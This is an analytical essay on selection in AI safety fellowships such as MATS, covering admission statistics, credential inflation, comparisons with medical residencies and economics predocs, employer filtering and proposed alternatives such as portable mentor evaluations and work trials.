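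Mentors may be rating fellows relative to each other and to other recent fellows, though, which is natural for someone who supervises a few at a time. The average rating could then stay at 7.4 even if every cohort were better than the last. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting every applicant in Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026, and more accomplished mentors may expect more of fellows.

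Performance scores would also barely show a modest improvement. Suppose application scores follow a bell curve. If the acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5%, the average application score of those admitted rises by about 0.3 standard deviations. If applications explain 25% of the variation in later performance, the upper figure MATS gives, the correlation is 0.5, so performance rises by half as much. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that is about 0.15 points, which would be easy to miss when averages already vary between 7.2 and 7.5.

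People close to MATS disagree about whether its participants have improved. In late 2025, one of its leaders wrote that the bar had risen with every program for four years, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently increased. The 2026 analysis doesn't support this for mentor ratings since cohort 6.0, although they may have risen earlier. Higher coding scores are weak evidence of better research, since they barely predicted mentors' ratings. A critic thought the median participant had obviously been getting worse, and complained that by the end of the program half the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival.

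Someone who took part in both cohort 4.0 and cohort 8.0 thought that quality had fallen slightly. They had met more impressive people in the earlier cohort, but also more who were very incompetent. If that impression is accurate, selection had removed the weakest people without finding more of the best ones. But this is only one person's memory of two groups, and a fairer test would be to have reviewers judge research from several cohorts without knowing which cohort produced it.

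### How prestige changes who applies

The critic conceded that later participants might be better machine learning researchers, but thought they had a weaker understanding of the problem the program exists to solve. As a program becomes more prestigious, its newer cohorts can be more technically skilled but less committed.

Suppose 150 people who care deeply about AI safety apply every year to a program with 100 places. The program receives 300 applications at first and 2,000 once it is famous, and the additional applicants mostly want a good line on their résumé. If the program selects only for research skill, and skill is unrelated to commitment, the share of committed people in a cohort falls from 50% to 7.5%. Meanwhile, the acceptance rate falls from 33% to 5%, so the program looks much more selective.

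The real change is surely smaller. Prestige attracts some people who come to care about safety during the program, and MATS considers applicants' motivation as well as their skill. But people who want the credential can learn what selectors like to hear, and have more reason to as the credential becomes more valuable. Another commenter gave a more innocent explanation for the change at MATS. MATS could fill its first cohorts with people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and many of them have already taken part.

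Someone who attended the first ARENA bootcamp and organized Pivotal's first fellowship thought that new programs attract people who trust the community and are willing to take a risk on an unproven project. They suspected that these traits loosely correlate with later success in AI safety, and suggested comparing fellowships to find out. The idea is plausible, but a program's founders may remember its first participants too fondly. An unknown program also has fewer applicants to choose from, and its graduates get a credential that many selectors won't recognize.

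### Paying for a publication record

When selectors reward papers, businesses can sell help with writing them. The comments on the *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* contain a long dispute about Algoverse's paid research program. The roadmap had listed only Algoverse's free fellowship, and its author also felt uneasy about the paid program. Every other program on the list is free for participants.

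Algoverse's founder agreed that the flood of conference submissions was a real problem, but called the company's own papers "a rounding error" within it. A commenter counted the papers at one 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found the founder listed as a co-author on 10 of 223, or 4.5%. The commenter also asked whether it was awkward to build a business on something the founder agreed was a problem. Both claims about the company's share can be true, because the founder meant the whole field and the commenter counted one workshop. But 4.5% is a lot for a single company, and its true share of the workshop may be higher because its papers don't have to list the founder.

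The founder argued more convincingly that Algoverse widens access. Students who get research experience for free tend to be at universities with good laboratories, and the founder had noticed while at Berkeley that many of them came from expensive private schools. Algoverse has worked with students from Egypt, Nepal and Ethiopia. For someone at a college without an AI laboratory, a $3,000 program may be the cheapest realistic way to get a mentor. But the founder admitted having no good figures on participants' incomes, so it is unclear how many lacked other options.

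Algoverse can contribute to credential inflation even if it makes access fairer. More applicants will have a workshop paper, so selectors who want to tell them apart will pay more attention to main-conference papers. Students who paid will have kept up with those who had a laboratory, while students who did neither will be further behind.

### Research counts among medical residents

Medicine has much better data on this kind of race. In the United States, a national system matches new doctors to residencies, the hospital programs where they train in a specialty. Applicants report how many research items they have, meaning abstracts, posters or presentations, and publications. The table shows averages from *Trends in research productivity among obstetrics and gynecology residency applicants* (Randall, Martinbianco and colleagues, 2026) and, for orthopedics, from *Escalating Research Output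 After the USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Transition*.

| Applicants | Earlier average | 2024 average |
|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology, matched | 4.2 (2016) | 9.0 |
| Obstetrics and gynecology, unmatched | 2.9 (2016) | 6.8 |
| Neurosurgery, matched | 13.4 (2016) | 37.4 |
| Orthopedic surgery, matched | 6.7 (2014) | 23.8 |

In obstetrics and gynecology, the average applicant who failed to match with a residency program in 2024 had more research than the average successful applicant in 2016. In most specialties, the average unmatched applicant in 2024 had more research than the average successful applicant in 2014, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Research Arms Race in Residency Selection* (2025). Unmatched neurosurgery applicants averaged 31.8 research items in 2024, more than twice the average for successful applicants in 2016. In *Defusing the Neurosurgery Arms Race*, Hilvert,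 Sundrani and colleagues (2026) call this a "positional arms race", in which a publication count helps only if it is higher than other applicants' counts.

More applicants per place can't fully explain why residency applicants do more research than they used to. In obstetrics and gynecology, the number of applicants rose by 27% between 2016 and 2024 and the share who matched fell from 91% to 85.7%, but the amount of research more than doubled. *Pre-Residency Research Engagement and Subsequent Publication Output Among Orthopaedic Surgery Applicants* reports that about 80% of orthopedics applicants matched throughout 2007 to 2014, yet their research activity doubled. Once applicants know what last year's successful candidates had, they may aim higher even if competition hasn't increased. Scarcity probably still matters, since *Publication Volume and Equity in Competitive Surgical Residency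 Programs* observes that research counts seem to rise most in the specialties with the fewest places per applicant.

Removing one measure can push applicants toward another. In 2022 the first part of the medical licensing exam switched from numerical scores to pass or fail, so residency programs could no longer use it to rank applicants. The orthopedics study found that research counts grew by about 1.3 items a year before the change and about 5.2 a year from 2022 to 2024. The 5.2 figure looks too high, because the study also reports a 44% rise over those two years, which is about 3.7 items a year and still nearly three times the earlier rate. Randall and colleagues warn that other things changed at the same time, such as the number of students taking a year off for research.

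MATS could face a similar problem. In its own analysis, MATS recommends giving less weight to the standardized coding test. Applicants who can no longer stand out by scoring well on it will look for other ways to do so, and writing more papers or completing more programs are obvious choices.

Harder work does not convincingly explain why medical residency applicants list more and more research. According to Hilvert and colleagues, one study found that most papers by medical students were case reports or reviews, and 59% had never been cited. The number of research items on applications also exaggerates how much students publish. Neurosurgery residents who started between 2017 and 2021 had an average of about 5.6 peer-reviewed papers and a median of three, far fewer than the number of items applicants list. In orthopedics, nearly half of applicants list unpublished manuscripts, and fewer than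 two thirds of those manuscripts are ever published.

In *Neurosurgery Program Directors’ Perspectives on the Role of Research in Residency Matching*, one director accepts the competition, saying that candidates for scarce places have to show they are above average in some way. The director sees "nothing bad about that" except that it is hard on applicants. This view is reasonable if the applicants who write the most papers also become the best neurosurgeons. Hilvert and colleagues want long-term studies to find out whether they do.

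The comparison with AI safety has limits because surgeons mainly treat patients, while AI safety fellows are training to do research, so a good paper is a sample of the work itself. But paper counts could become misleading in AI safety too, if applicants split one project into several papers or choose easy questions they can publish before the next deadline.

### Predoctoral jobs in economics

Economics has a closer equivalent to the fellowships. Many people who want an economics PhD first spend a year or two as a full-time research assistant, in a job called a "predoc". Like a mentored fellowship, a predoc offers training, a salary and a reference from a senior researcher. Competition for PhD places is severe, and MIT's economics department accepts about 3% of applicants.

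The predoc may help less than applicants expect. In *Apply or Defer?*, Laux (2024) analyzed 16 years of survey data from an online forum for applicants and found no statistical evidence that a full-time predoc helped people get into higher-ranked programs or improved their chance of getting into a top-10 or top-30 program. Scoring above 168 out of 170 on the quantitative section of the GRE, a standardized test, made no difference to program rank either.

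A predoc could still be useful, because people with weaker applications may be more likely to do one, and it may bring them up to the level of people who didn't need it. Forum users choose whether to report their results, so those who do may not be typical. But the finding fits the example with 100 places, in which a credential stops giving people an advantage once most of their serious rivals have it.

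Stricter admission doesn't guarantee better research later. Conley and Önder (2014) studied people who received PhDs from leading economics departments between 1986 and 2000. Half of the graduates of the most elite departments published almost nothing in the first six years after graduating, and graduates of some good but less famous departments did about as well as those from the elite ones.

Getting a predoc has also become competitive. In PREDOC's *PRE Workshop 2026 Recordings* (2026), a panelist says that earlier research experience isn't strictly required for these jobs but is very helpful. Students seeking their first research experience through a predoc therefore have to compete with people who already have some. MATS describes earlier AI safety experience in almost the same words as the panelist.

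## How employers use fellowship admission as a filter

Applicants collect credentials partly because they expect employers to value them. The most direct account of what AI safety employers look for comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. Most interviewees were team leads, program leads, founders or hiring managers. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, government bodies and funders. The interviews were mainly about technical work, so the findings on governance come from a smaller sample.

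John Teichman conducted all the interviews, analyzed them and wrote the report for MATS. It updates a report by yams, Jones and colleagues, who conducted 31 interviews in early 2024. Teichman presents his findings as a synthesis of impressions and gives few counts, so readers usually can't tell how many interviewees held a particular view.

### From scarce supervisors to trusted references

According to the report, senior researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few junior people before the quality of supervision drops. More funding doesn't change that. Organizations therefore prefer people who need little supervision. They also fear hiring the wrong person, who would take up time that a better hire could have used. To avoid this, they rely on their own experience working with a candidate or on a calibrated reference, which a fellowship mentor can supply.

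AI tools may be making employers even less willing to train people. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written badly designed code, but junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organizations expected that they would need fewer junior people for purely technical tasks within two to five years.

The argument doesn't fit every employer. Some larger organizations had enough senior staff to take on more people but couldn't get the positions approved, so better references wouldn't create jobs there.

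MATS has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring, since it runs one and asks for donations in the same post. But the report also includes findings unfavorable to MATS, such as the complaint that three months can be too short to judge a researcher's independence. The argument is plausible despite MATS's interest, but it would be more convincing with evidence of what employers do as well as what they say, such as the share of recent hires who came with a reference from a mentor the employer knew.

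### A program's name and a mentor's judgment

The interviews support trusting a mentor who watched an applicant work. They give much less support to trusting the name of the mentor's program, although the two are easy to confuse because both appear in the same application.

In the example with 1,000 applicants, admission to the fellowship raises the chance that someone is strong from 10% to 36%. Suppose mentors then strongly recommend 60% of the strong fellows and 10% of the others. A fellow with a strong recommendation has a 77% chance of being strong, and a fellow without one has a 20% chance. Both list the same fellowship on their résumés, so an employer who looks only at that line treats them as equals.

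Mentors can be wrong, and they may be generous to people they have spent months training. An employer who relies on their recommendations still depends on the fellowship's admission decisions, because a mentor can't recommend someone who never got in. A strong applicant whom the fellowship rejected needs a recommendation from someone else the employer trusts.

### What job advertisements ask for

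At least one employer names a training program in a job advertisement. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting (deadline June 7, 2026) is for a team that studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable. For research scientists, it lists earlier mentorship or training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", among four kinds of experience that are useful but not expected of everyone. The equivalent list for research engineers doesn't mention training programs.

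Candidates for both roles must have a record of good work, which can include blog posts as well as papers. They may also face a technical assessment and several interviews. Having MATS on a résumé could therefore help someone pass the first review at UK AISI, but they would still have to do well in the later stages.

Other advertisements focus on experience and ability. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, requires significant experience in software engineering or machine learning for its Research Engineer position. It suggests earlier jobs, open-source contributions and academic publications as evidence. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials.

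These are only a few advertisements, and an employer's stated criteria may differ from what a busy reviewer notices. In the 25 interviews from 2026 with career changers and employers, hiring managers described receiving hundreds of applications for a single role, and one organization had received 670. Estimates of the time spent on each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, and 30 seconds is enough to recognize a fellowship's name but not to judge a paper.

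### What placement figures count

Fellowships often advertise the share of their alumni who found work in AI safety. They differ in which alumni they include and what they count as success.

| Source | Figure | People covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts | Going on to work in AI safety or security |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents from the first four programs | A job or internship in alignment (49%), or independent alignment research (29%) |
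| MATS, call for its ninth cohort | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working in AI safety or security |
| MATS, call for Winter 2027 | 75% | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | Working in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic, advertisement for cohorts from July 2026 | Over 40% | Fellows in previous cohorts | Receiving a full-time offer |
| Anthropic, call for its January cohort | Over 35% | Fellows in past cohorts | Joining Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety |

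LASR Labs doesn't say how many alumni its 90% figure covers or how long after the program it counted them. Its examples of where alumni have gone include Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office and the funder Coefficient Giving. It also says many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or do safety research in a PhD program. The 90% may therefore include many people who haven't been hired as researchers. LASR Labs also recommends its program to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so people with other plans are less likely to be in its cohorts.

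Nonresponse is the largest source of uncertainty in the 2024 MATS survey. The 72 respondents were 46% of those eligible, so about 157 alumni could have answered. About 56 of the respondents reported working on alignment. The true share could therefore range from 36%, if no nonrespondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to fill in the form.

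The share of respondents working in AI safety also depends on how that work is defined. In the follow-up of the 2024 extension, 61% of the 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety, but MATS found only 6%, or one person, at technical safety organizations.

The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 is harder to use. MATS's table of results by cohort implies that about 95% of the 106 people analyzed worked at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. At least three quarters would have to be in both categories. That is possible if a safety team at Anthropic counts as both, but the table also puts all 18 respondents from one of the newest cohorts at frontier labs. MATS's written summary gives a range of "50–80%+" for work at safety organizations, which doesn't match the table. Both describe a sample that leans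 toward successful alumni.

The share of alumni that MATS advertises as working in the field fell from 80% to 75%, but the later figure includes people who graduated in 2025 and had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are doing worse. Between those two figures, MATS's call for Summer 2026 put the share at about 80% without giving a cutoff date, so readers couldn't tell whether it included recent graduates.

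Anthropic's figures are narrower because they cover only full-time jobs at Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't explain why the share of fellows who received an offer is higher than the share who joined. Some fellows may have turned down offers. The newer figure also covers more cohorts, and later fellows may have been less likely to get an offer. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, which makes a high conversion rate more likely.

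A 35% conversion rate is good evidence that Anthropic uses its fellowship for hiring. The company has watched the fellows work for four months, so it doesn't need to rely on another organization's admission decision. The rate is weaker evidence of how a different employer would treat "Anthropic Fellow" on a résumé.

### Why placement rates can't show what a program caused

To measure a fellowship's effect, we would have to know how many of its alumni would have found the same kind of work without it. With a placement rate of 80 out of 100 fellows, the program could have added five people to AI safety, if 75 would have worked in the field anyway, or 50, if only 30 would have.

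Comparing alumni with rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem, because the program tried to pick the better candidates. Suppose the fellowship in the example teaches nothing, and employers ignore it and hire half of all strong people and 5% of the others. They would still hire 21% of the alumni and 8% of the rejected applicants.

Employers can also raise a program's placement rate by using it as a filter. If they interview only alumni, alumni will get all the jobs. The program's staff could then cite that rate as a reason for employers to keep trusting the program, even if the applicants it rejected would have done the jobs just as well.

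A fellowship can also affect a fellow and the field differently. If it helps 20 people get jobs and the number of jobs is fixed, 20 others miss out, so the field may have better staff but not more of them.

### Hiring only alumni

An employer can have good reason to filter by fellowship admission even if it doesn't believe the fellowship had any effect on the fellows. Of the 1,000 applicants in the example, 112 got into the fellowship and 888 didn't. The table shows what an employer would find in each group.

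| | Alumni | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 888 |
| Strong people | 40 | 60 |
| Interviews per strong candidate | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Share strong among those who pass an imperfect interview | 83% | 39% |

The third row assumes that an interview always reveals whether someone is strong. If each interview takes three hours of senior staff time, finding one strong candidate takes about eight hours among the alumni and 44 among the others. That is a large saving for an organization with few senior people.

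The last row makes the more realistic assumption that 90% of strong people and 10% of the others pass the interview. An alum who passes is then very likely to be strong, while most outsiders who pass are not, because so many of the outsiders interviewed are weaker. For an employer who is mainly afraid of a bad hire, this is a better reason to prefer alumni than saving time on interviews.

But an employer who hires only alumni misses 60 of the 100 strong people. It can reduce this loss by giving outsiders a work test before the interview. If the test passes 40% of the strong outsiders and 8% of the other outsiders, the employer interviews 90 people to find 24 strong ones, or about 3.8 interviews per strong person. That is close to the figure for alumni, although someone has to mark 888 tests.

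How much the filter harms the field depends on the number of jobs. If there are 30, employers can fill all of them with strong alumni, and the main loss is that some of the 60 excluded candidates might have been better still. If there are 70, at least 30 stay empty or go to weaker people while strong candidates go without an interview. The shortage of supervisors suggests that the field is nearer to the first case for junior researchers, since many of the 60 would have nobody to supervise them. It may be nearer to the second for experienced staff. In the 2026 interviews, people described positions that stayed open for months and employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than risk the wrong hire.

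Employers also have too little reason to search among outsiders themselves. An employer that spends 44 hours finding a strong outsider does all the work, but other organizations benefit if that person later joins them or trains their future staff. This resembles Becker's point that an employer who pays for general training can't keep the gains. Some of the 60 will get into a fellowship on a later attempt, so part of the loss is delay.

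### When several employers repeat one mistake

One employer's filter does limited damage if other employers use different filters. The risk is greater if they all rely on the same admission decision, which can start an informational cascade of the kind Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) shows that following earlier choices can be rational for each person and still lead to an inefficient result.

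To see how a cascade could arise in hiring, suppose an applicant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each selector forms the right opinion of her 70% of the time. Each selector can see the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

A fellowship forms a bad opinion of an applicant and rejects her, and then the first employer does the same. The second employer likes her, but two bad opinions outweigh one good one, and the chance that she is strong is only 30%, so it rejects her too. The third employer realizes that the second would have rejected her whatever it thought, so the second's decision adds no information. The third therefore faces the same calculation and also rejects her, as does every employer after it.

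The chance that the first two selectors both judge a strong applicant to be weak is 9%. If ten selectors each followed their own opinion, the chance that all of them would reject her would be about six in a million.

Better evidence can stop the cascade. If the second employer had a work test that was right 90% of the time and she passed it, the chance that she was strong would be 62%, and the employer would hire her.

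AI safety employers probably don't often reject applicants solely because others did, since they seldom see whom others have turned down. A résumé without MATS on it could belong to someone who was rejected or someone who never applied. Admissions are easier to see, so a mistaken one can influence later decisions. For example, a fellowship may admit a weak applicant, an employer may hire them because of the fellowship, and the next employer may count the fellowship and the job as two separate recommendations.

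Employers can also make the same mistake without watching each other. If three organizations interview only alumni of the same fellowship, all three miss the same 60 strong applicants it rejected. If each instead judged all 1,000 applicants independently, as accurately as the fellowship did, all three would miss only about 22 of the strong ones, and ten such employers would all miss fewer than one.

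An employer that hires only fellowship alumni will find it hard to notice when it has passed over good candidates. It sees that many of its hires do well and concludes that the filter works, but it never finds out how the people it excluded would have done. An employer that occasionally hires a promising candidate who hasn't done a fellowship gets some evidence about this, and other organizations can learn from it if they see that person succeed.

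### Research fellowships as a filter for other jobs

The filter makes most sense when the job resembles the fellowship. Christopher Clay, who collected the LinkedIn data on fellows, argues that it works badly for jobs in operations, policy and management. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety and knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. None of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants.

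According to Clay, people who get into research fellowships are more likely to stay in the field, so employers later hire many of their managers, advocates and policy staff from this group. These people may be working in jobs that use only their second-strongest skill. Someone at the 94th percentile for research might narrowly miss a research fellowship but be at the 99th percentile for government work or advocacy. Clay has medium to low confidence in this part of the argument.

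An employer that filters applicants for policy jobs by admission to a research fellowship could miss most of the best candidates. Suppose 1,000 people want to work on AI safety and the fellowship admits the 50 best researchers. If research skill and policy skill were unrelated, only two or three of the 50 best policy people would get in. Even if the correlation were 0.5, about 12 would.

Clay also thinks fellowships distort how employers judge commitment. He compares two candidates for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. The other has an MBA and years of management experience at a technology company, and has run an AI safety group in their free time. Clay expects many employers to see the MATS alum as more committed, although MATS was just part of that person's career as a researcher.

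An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the MATS alum for a different reason. They said they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, but couldn't give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked as a civil servant agreed, and described teaching mathematics to nontechnical people at an effective altruism organization, where all the students dropped out.

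These replies are convincing for someone who will lead technical researchers, but they don't apply to an accountant, an event organizer or a person who explains AI policy to members of Congress. The hiring manager also said that candidates rarely had trouble showing enough commitment, and had hired four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's candidates. But the manager conceded that MATS alumni have another advantage, because "we understand what MATS is, and what excellence at it looks like." Two or three of the four hires might have been rejected by a résumé reader who didn't recognize what made them unusual.

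That supports a weaker version of Clay's argument. Employers may value a research fellowship even for a job unrelated to research because they know how to interpret it, while they can infer little from ten years at an unfamiliar organization. In the 2026 interviews, three organizations reported difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values where candidates benefited from familiarity with the community, such as having attended its events and taken part in its programs.

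MATS doesn't appear to require research experience of its own staff. For its *Research Manager* role, it accepts two to five years of project or people management experience as an alternative to research. Ideal candidates for its *Recruiting Lead* role have experience running recruitment.

For policy jobs, the MATS interviews suggest that employers filter for government experience instead. Interviewees thought many technically strong candidates lacked this experience and didn't understand how institutions make policy. They thought much of this knowledge couldn't be learned from reading. A research fellowship could help such a candidate understand AI, but months in a congressional office would be better evidence that they can do the job.

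Relevant experience doesn't always predict performance either. One organization in the 2026 interviews found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. A candidate whose background looked less suitable did best by setting priorities well, working thoroughly and using independent judgment.

### Routes that bypass fellowships

Some people who work on safety at AI companies never go through a fellowship, because they were already employees when they started that work. MATS's interviewees distinguished research jobs, which test new ideas, from implementation jobs, which put those ideas into products. An engineer in an implementation job might have to make a model's output less harmful without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. AI companies fill these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems.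 The work requires senior engineering skills, and people can't practice it outside the company.

So a software engineer like Ines could also take an ordinary engineering job at an AI company and try to transfer to a safety team later. She would earn a salary throughout and wouldn't need a paper, but she might wait years for an opening, and MATS gives no figures on how often this happens. Outside fellows have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they have specific expertise such as testing language models.

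Other employers assess candidates themselves rather than relying on another program's admission decision. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research, offers visiting positions of one to three months to see whether someone would suit a full-time job. These visits serve much the same purpose as a fellowship. In its advertisement, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, the center says it expects to invite about half of visitors to stay. It hires people directly only if they have a research record that others can easily judge.

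Organizations can also look for people instead of waiting for applications. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, and that established professionals are unlikely to give up a good job for a three-month program with no guarantee of work afterward. It recommends an approach tried by the organizers of an event called Praxis, who used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade, invited them to two days of talks about AI safety, and then helped those who were interested with applications. Under the proposal, a grant would pay for participants' move into the field, and organizers would match some of them with cofounders or advisers.

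A track record in another field doesn't depend on fellowship admissions, so this approach could reach strong people whom the usual filter misses. But winning debates is weak evidence that someone will do well in an AI safety job. One commenter worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. They also thought that filters for commitment were underrated, and that the difficulty of entering the field might help select people who really cared. They added that family responsibilities could stop even a very committed person, in which case the filter would be measuring circumstances rather than commitment.

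## Ways to make a completed program more informative

Employers filter by fellowship admission partly because they can check it in seconds, while better evidence takes time to collect. Some of the employers MATS interviewed want mentors to write a standard evaluation that fellows can take with them, and some want four-week work trials. A MATS fellow has suggested that fellowships write letters for promising people they reject. MATS has considered asking applicants what they built or published instead of counting the programs they attended.

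### Evaluations that fellows take with them

Mentors could evaluate all fellows on the same qualities, such as research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that employers can compare fellows from different mentors. At MATS this would take little extra work, because mentors already score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment.

A form with four scores may tell an employer little more than a single grade. For MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, MATS used principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of several scores that captures the most variation. In cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, one sum with roughly equal weights captured 60% to 69% of the variation in mentors' scores. (MATS's summary puts the upper end at 80%, but no cohort in its table is above 69%.) Four unrelated scores would give 25%,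 and four identical ones 100%. If every pair of scores had the same correlation r, the formula would be

share = (1 + 3r) / 4

and the MATS figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's overall impression of a fellow raises or lowers every score. People who are good at one part of research may also tend to be good at the others. Scores from a single mentor can't separate these explanations.

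Correlations of about 0.5 are low enough that the answers could also reflect a second judgment. In all four cohorts, a second component captured another 21% to 23% of the variation, close to the 25% that each question would account for if the four were unrelated. MATS doesn't say what this component represents, but the coding test scores are a clue. In cohort 8.0, they correlated at about −0.1 with domain skill and research execution, and at −0.33 with AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. The pattern was weaker in cohort 7.0 and barely present in cohort 9.0. Mentors may therefore be judging research ability and, partly separately, how well fellows understand and care about AI safety, but with about 60 to 70 fellows per cohort, this is only a guess.

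If this is right, two grades would give most of the information that four do, and the rest of the form could ask for facts. A mentor could say who chose the research question, which decisions the fellow made without help, and what the fellow did when an experiment failed. An employer would learn more about the fellow's independence from those answers than from a score of 8 out of 10.

Employers also need to know what a mentor means by a rating of 8. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, so many mentors supervise only one or two fellows at a time. Neel Nanda has supervised about 50 junior researchers, so he can compare a fellow with many others. A standard form would make a first-time mentor's evaluation look more comparable than it is. The form should at least ask how many people the mentor has supervised and where this fellow ranks among them.

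Asking a second person would help with the halo effect. Research on US Army personnel ratings from the early 1920s, described in a review by Saal (1980), concluded that averaging several people's judgments gave more accurate ratings than relying on one. But the second judgment has to be a good one. MATS also has reviewers grade the research plans fellows write during the program, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts). The grades' correlations with later publications were close to zero. An employer who received both the grade and the mentor's rating might learn no more than from the rating alone.

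The largest risk is that mentors will inflate their scores once those scores affect fellows' careers. A mentor who gives an honest 6 harms their own fellow if everyone else gives an 8. Sending the evaluation directly to employers, with the fellow's consent, might keep mentors more candid. Fellows could still block a poor evaluation by refusing consent, though, and employers would soon become suspicious of anyone who refused.

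### Letters between fellowships

Letters for rejected applicants could help the next program identify some of the 60 strong people whom the fellowship turns away in the example with 1,000 applicants, and reduce the work of reviewing them.

Suppose the fellowship writes letters for 60 people who nearly got in, 15 of whom are strong. A second program that admits everyone with a letter saves 60 reviews and gets all 15 strong people, but it also admits 45 weaker ones. If it instead reviews all 60 with the usual error rates, it admits six strong people and about four weaker ones. Neither approach helps the 45 strong applicants who got no place and no letter.

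A specific letter takes much longer to write than a standard rejection, and most of the benefit goes to other programs. The fellow who proposed the letters thought that only the big programs, such as MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program, could make them normal. Some organizations already do part of this. SPAR has a separate rejection letter for its top 10%, and the Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and puts them on talent lists.

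Programs can share evidence about applicants and still make their own decisions, as MATS and Astra do. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, an applicant who writes as yeedrag (2025) reports that people who applied to both could use the same references and coding score. MATS gave yeedrag a work test but no offer, while Astra set its own five-hour research assessment and accepted them. This is one applicant's case.

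Reusing the coding score saved yeedrag only two of the about 60 hours spent applying to seven programs. Shared materials can also mislead both programs, and the coding score came from a kind of test that hardly predicted mentors' ratings at MATS.

The applicant who drew up the readiness grid has suggested going further, with a shared database that records whether each rejected person was a near miss, needed more training or was unlikely ever to succeed. The applicant says people are already working on one, though it may conflict with data protection law. Programs seldom see each other's rejections now. With the database, if a hasty reviewer marked someone as unlikely ever to succeed, every later selector would see it.

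Letters that applicants control are safer, because applicants can leave out an unfavorable one. But if most narrowly rejected applicants had letters, selectors might start to hold a missing letter against people. A program could reduce the harm by sending the applicant's answers without its own verdict, at least until the second program has made a first assessment.

### Four-week work trials

In a work trial, a candidate does real work for a few weeks while the employer or a mentor watches. Some employers told MATS that a four-week format would let them screen four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship, but would produce less research. Three trials fit into 12 weeks, so the shorter format alone would only triple the number of people screened. To screen 4.5 times as many, supervisors would also need to take about one and a half times as many people at once.

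The next table applies this to the 1,000 applicants. It assumes the trial has 500 places and admits 80 of the strong applicants. Supervisors see less of each person than they would in a fellowship, so they recommend 50% of the strong participants and 15% of the others, instead of 60% and 10%. Employers then give the imperfect interview from the earlier example, which 90% of strong people and 10% of the others pass.

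| | Three-month fellowship | Four-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 112 | 500 |
| Strong people admitted | 40 | 80 |
| People recommended | 31 | 103 |
| Share strong among those recommended | 77% | 39% |
| Strong people who pass the interview | 22 | 36 |
| Others who pass the interview | 1 | 6 |

The trial identifies 14 more strong people. But each recommendation is weaker evidence that someone is strong, so employers have to hold 72 more interviews, and they end up with more weak hires. The trade is worth making if employers have jobs for 36 people, but not if they have jobs for only 20, because the fellowship already supplies enough people to fill those.

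The trial also takes more of participants' time, 2,000 weeks in total compared with about 1,340, and 397 of the 500 participants leave without a recommendation. Even with pay, someone with a permanent job may be unable to take four weeks off for a one-in-five chance of a recommendation.

Other employers in the same interviews wanted longer evaluations instead. A four-week trial would be worse than a fellowship at showing who can work independently, and it might favor people who produce something quickly over those who spend the first three weeks finding a better question.

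Nanda's stream at MATS avoids this conflict by putting a short trial before a long fellowship. It has done so since at least Winter 2023–24, when, according to MATS, a month of remote training ended in a research sprint that helped decide who continued. In the version Nanda describes in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, participants get a stipend for a five-week online phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs on a two-week sprint, and those with the best projects go on to the fellowship.

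People who don't continue still benefit from the trial. In cohort 8.0, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. So a trial can still produce some research, at least when the mentor keeps helping afterward. Nanda also reports that the median participant considered the trial 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. But he warns that some people find the competition very stressful, and most live events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. UK time, the middle of the night in much of Asia.

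When a pair's project succeeds, Nanda also has to decide how much each partner contributed. An employer has much the same problem with a paper from a LASR Labs team, but Nanda has watched the partners for five weeks.

### Asking what applicants have made

The easiest proposal to implement is to change a question on a form. MATS found that the number of kinds of safety engagement barely predicted rankings, and suggested asking, "what did you build / publish / contribute?" This would give credit for depth, which the count doesn't measure. Reviewers would need more time, because they would have to read projects instead of counting ticks.

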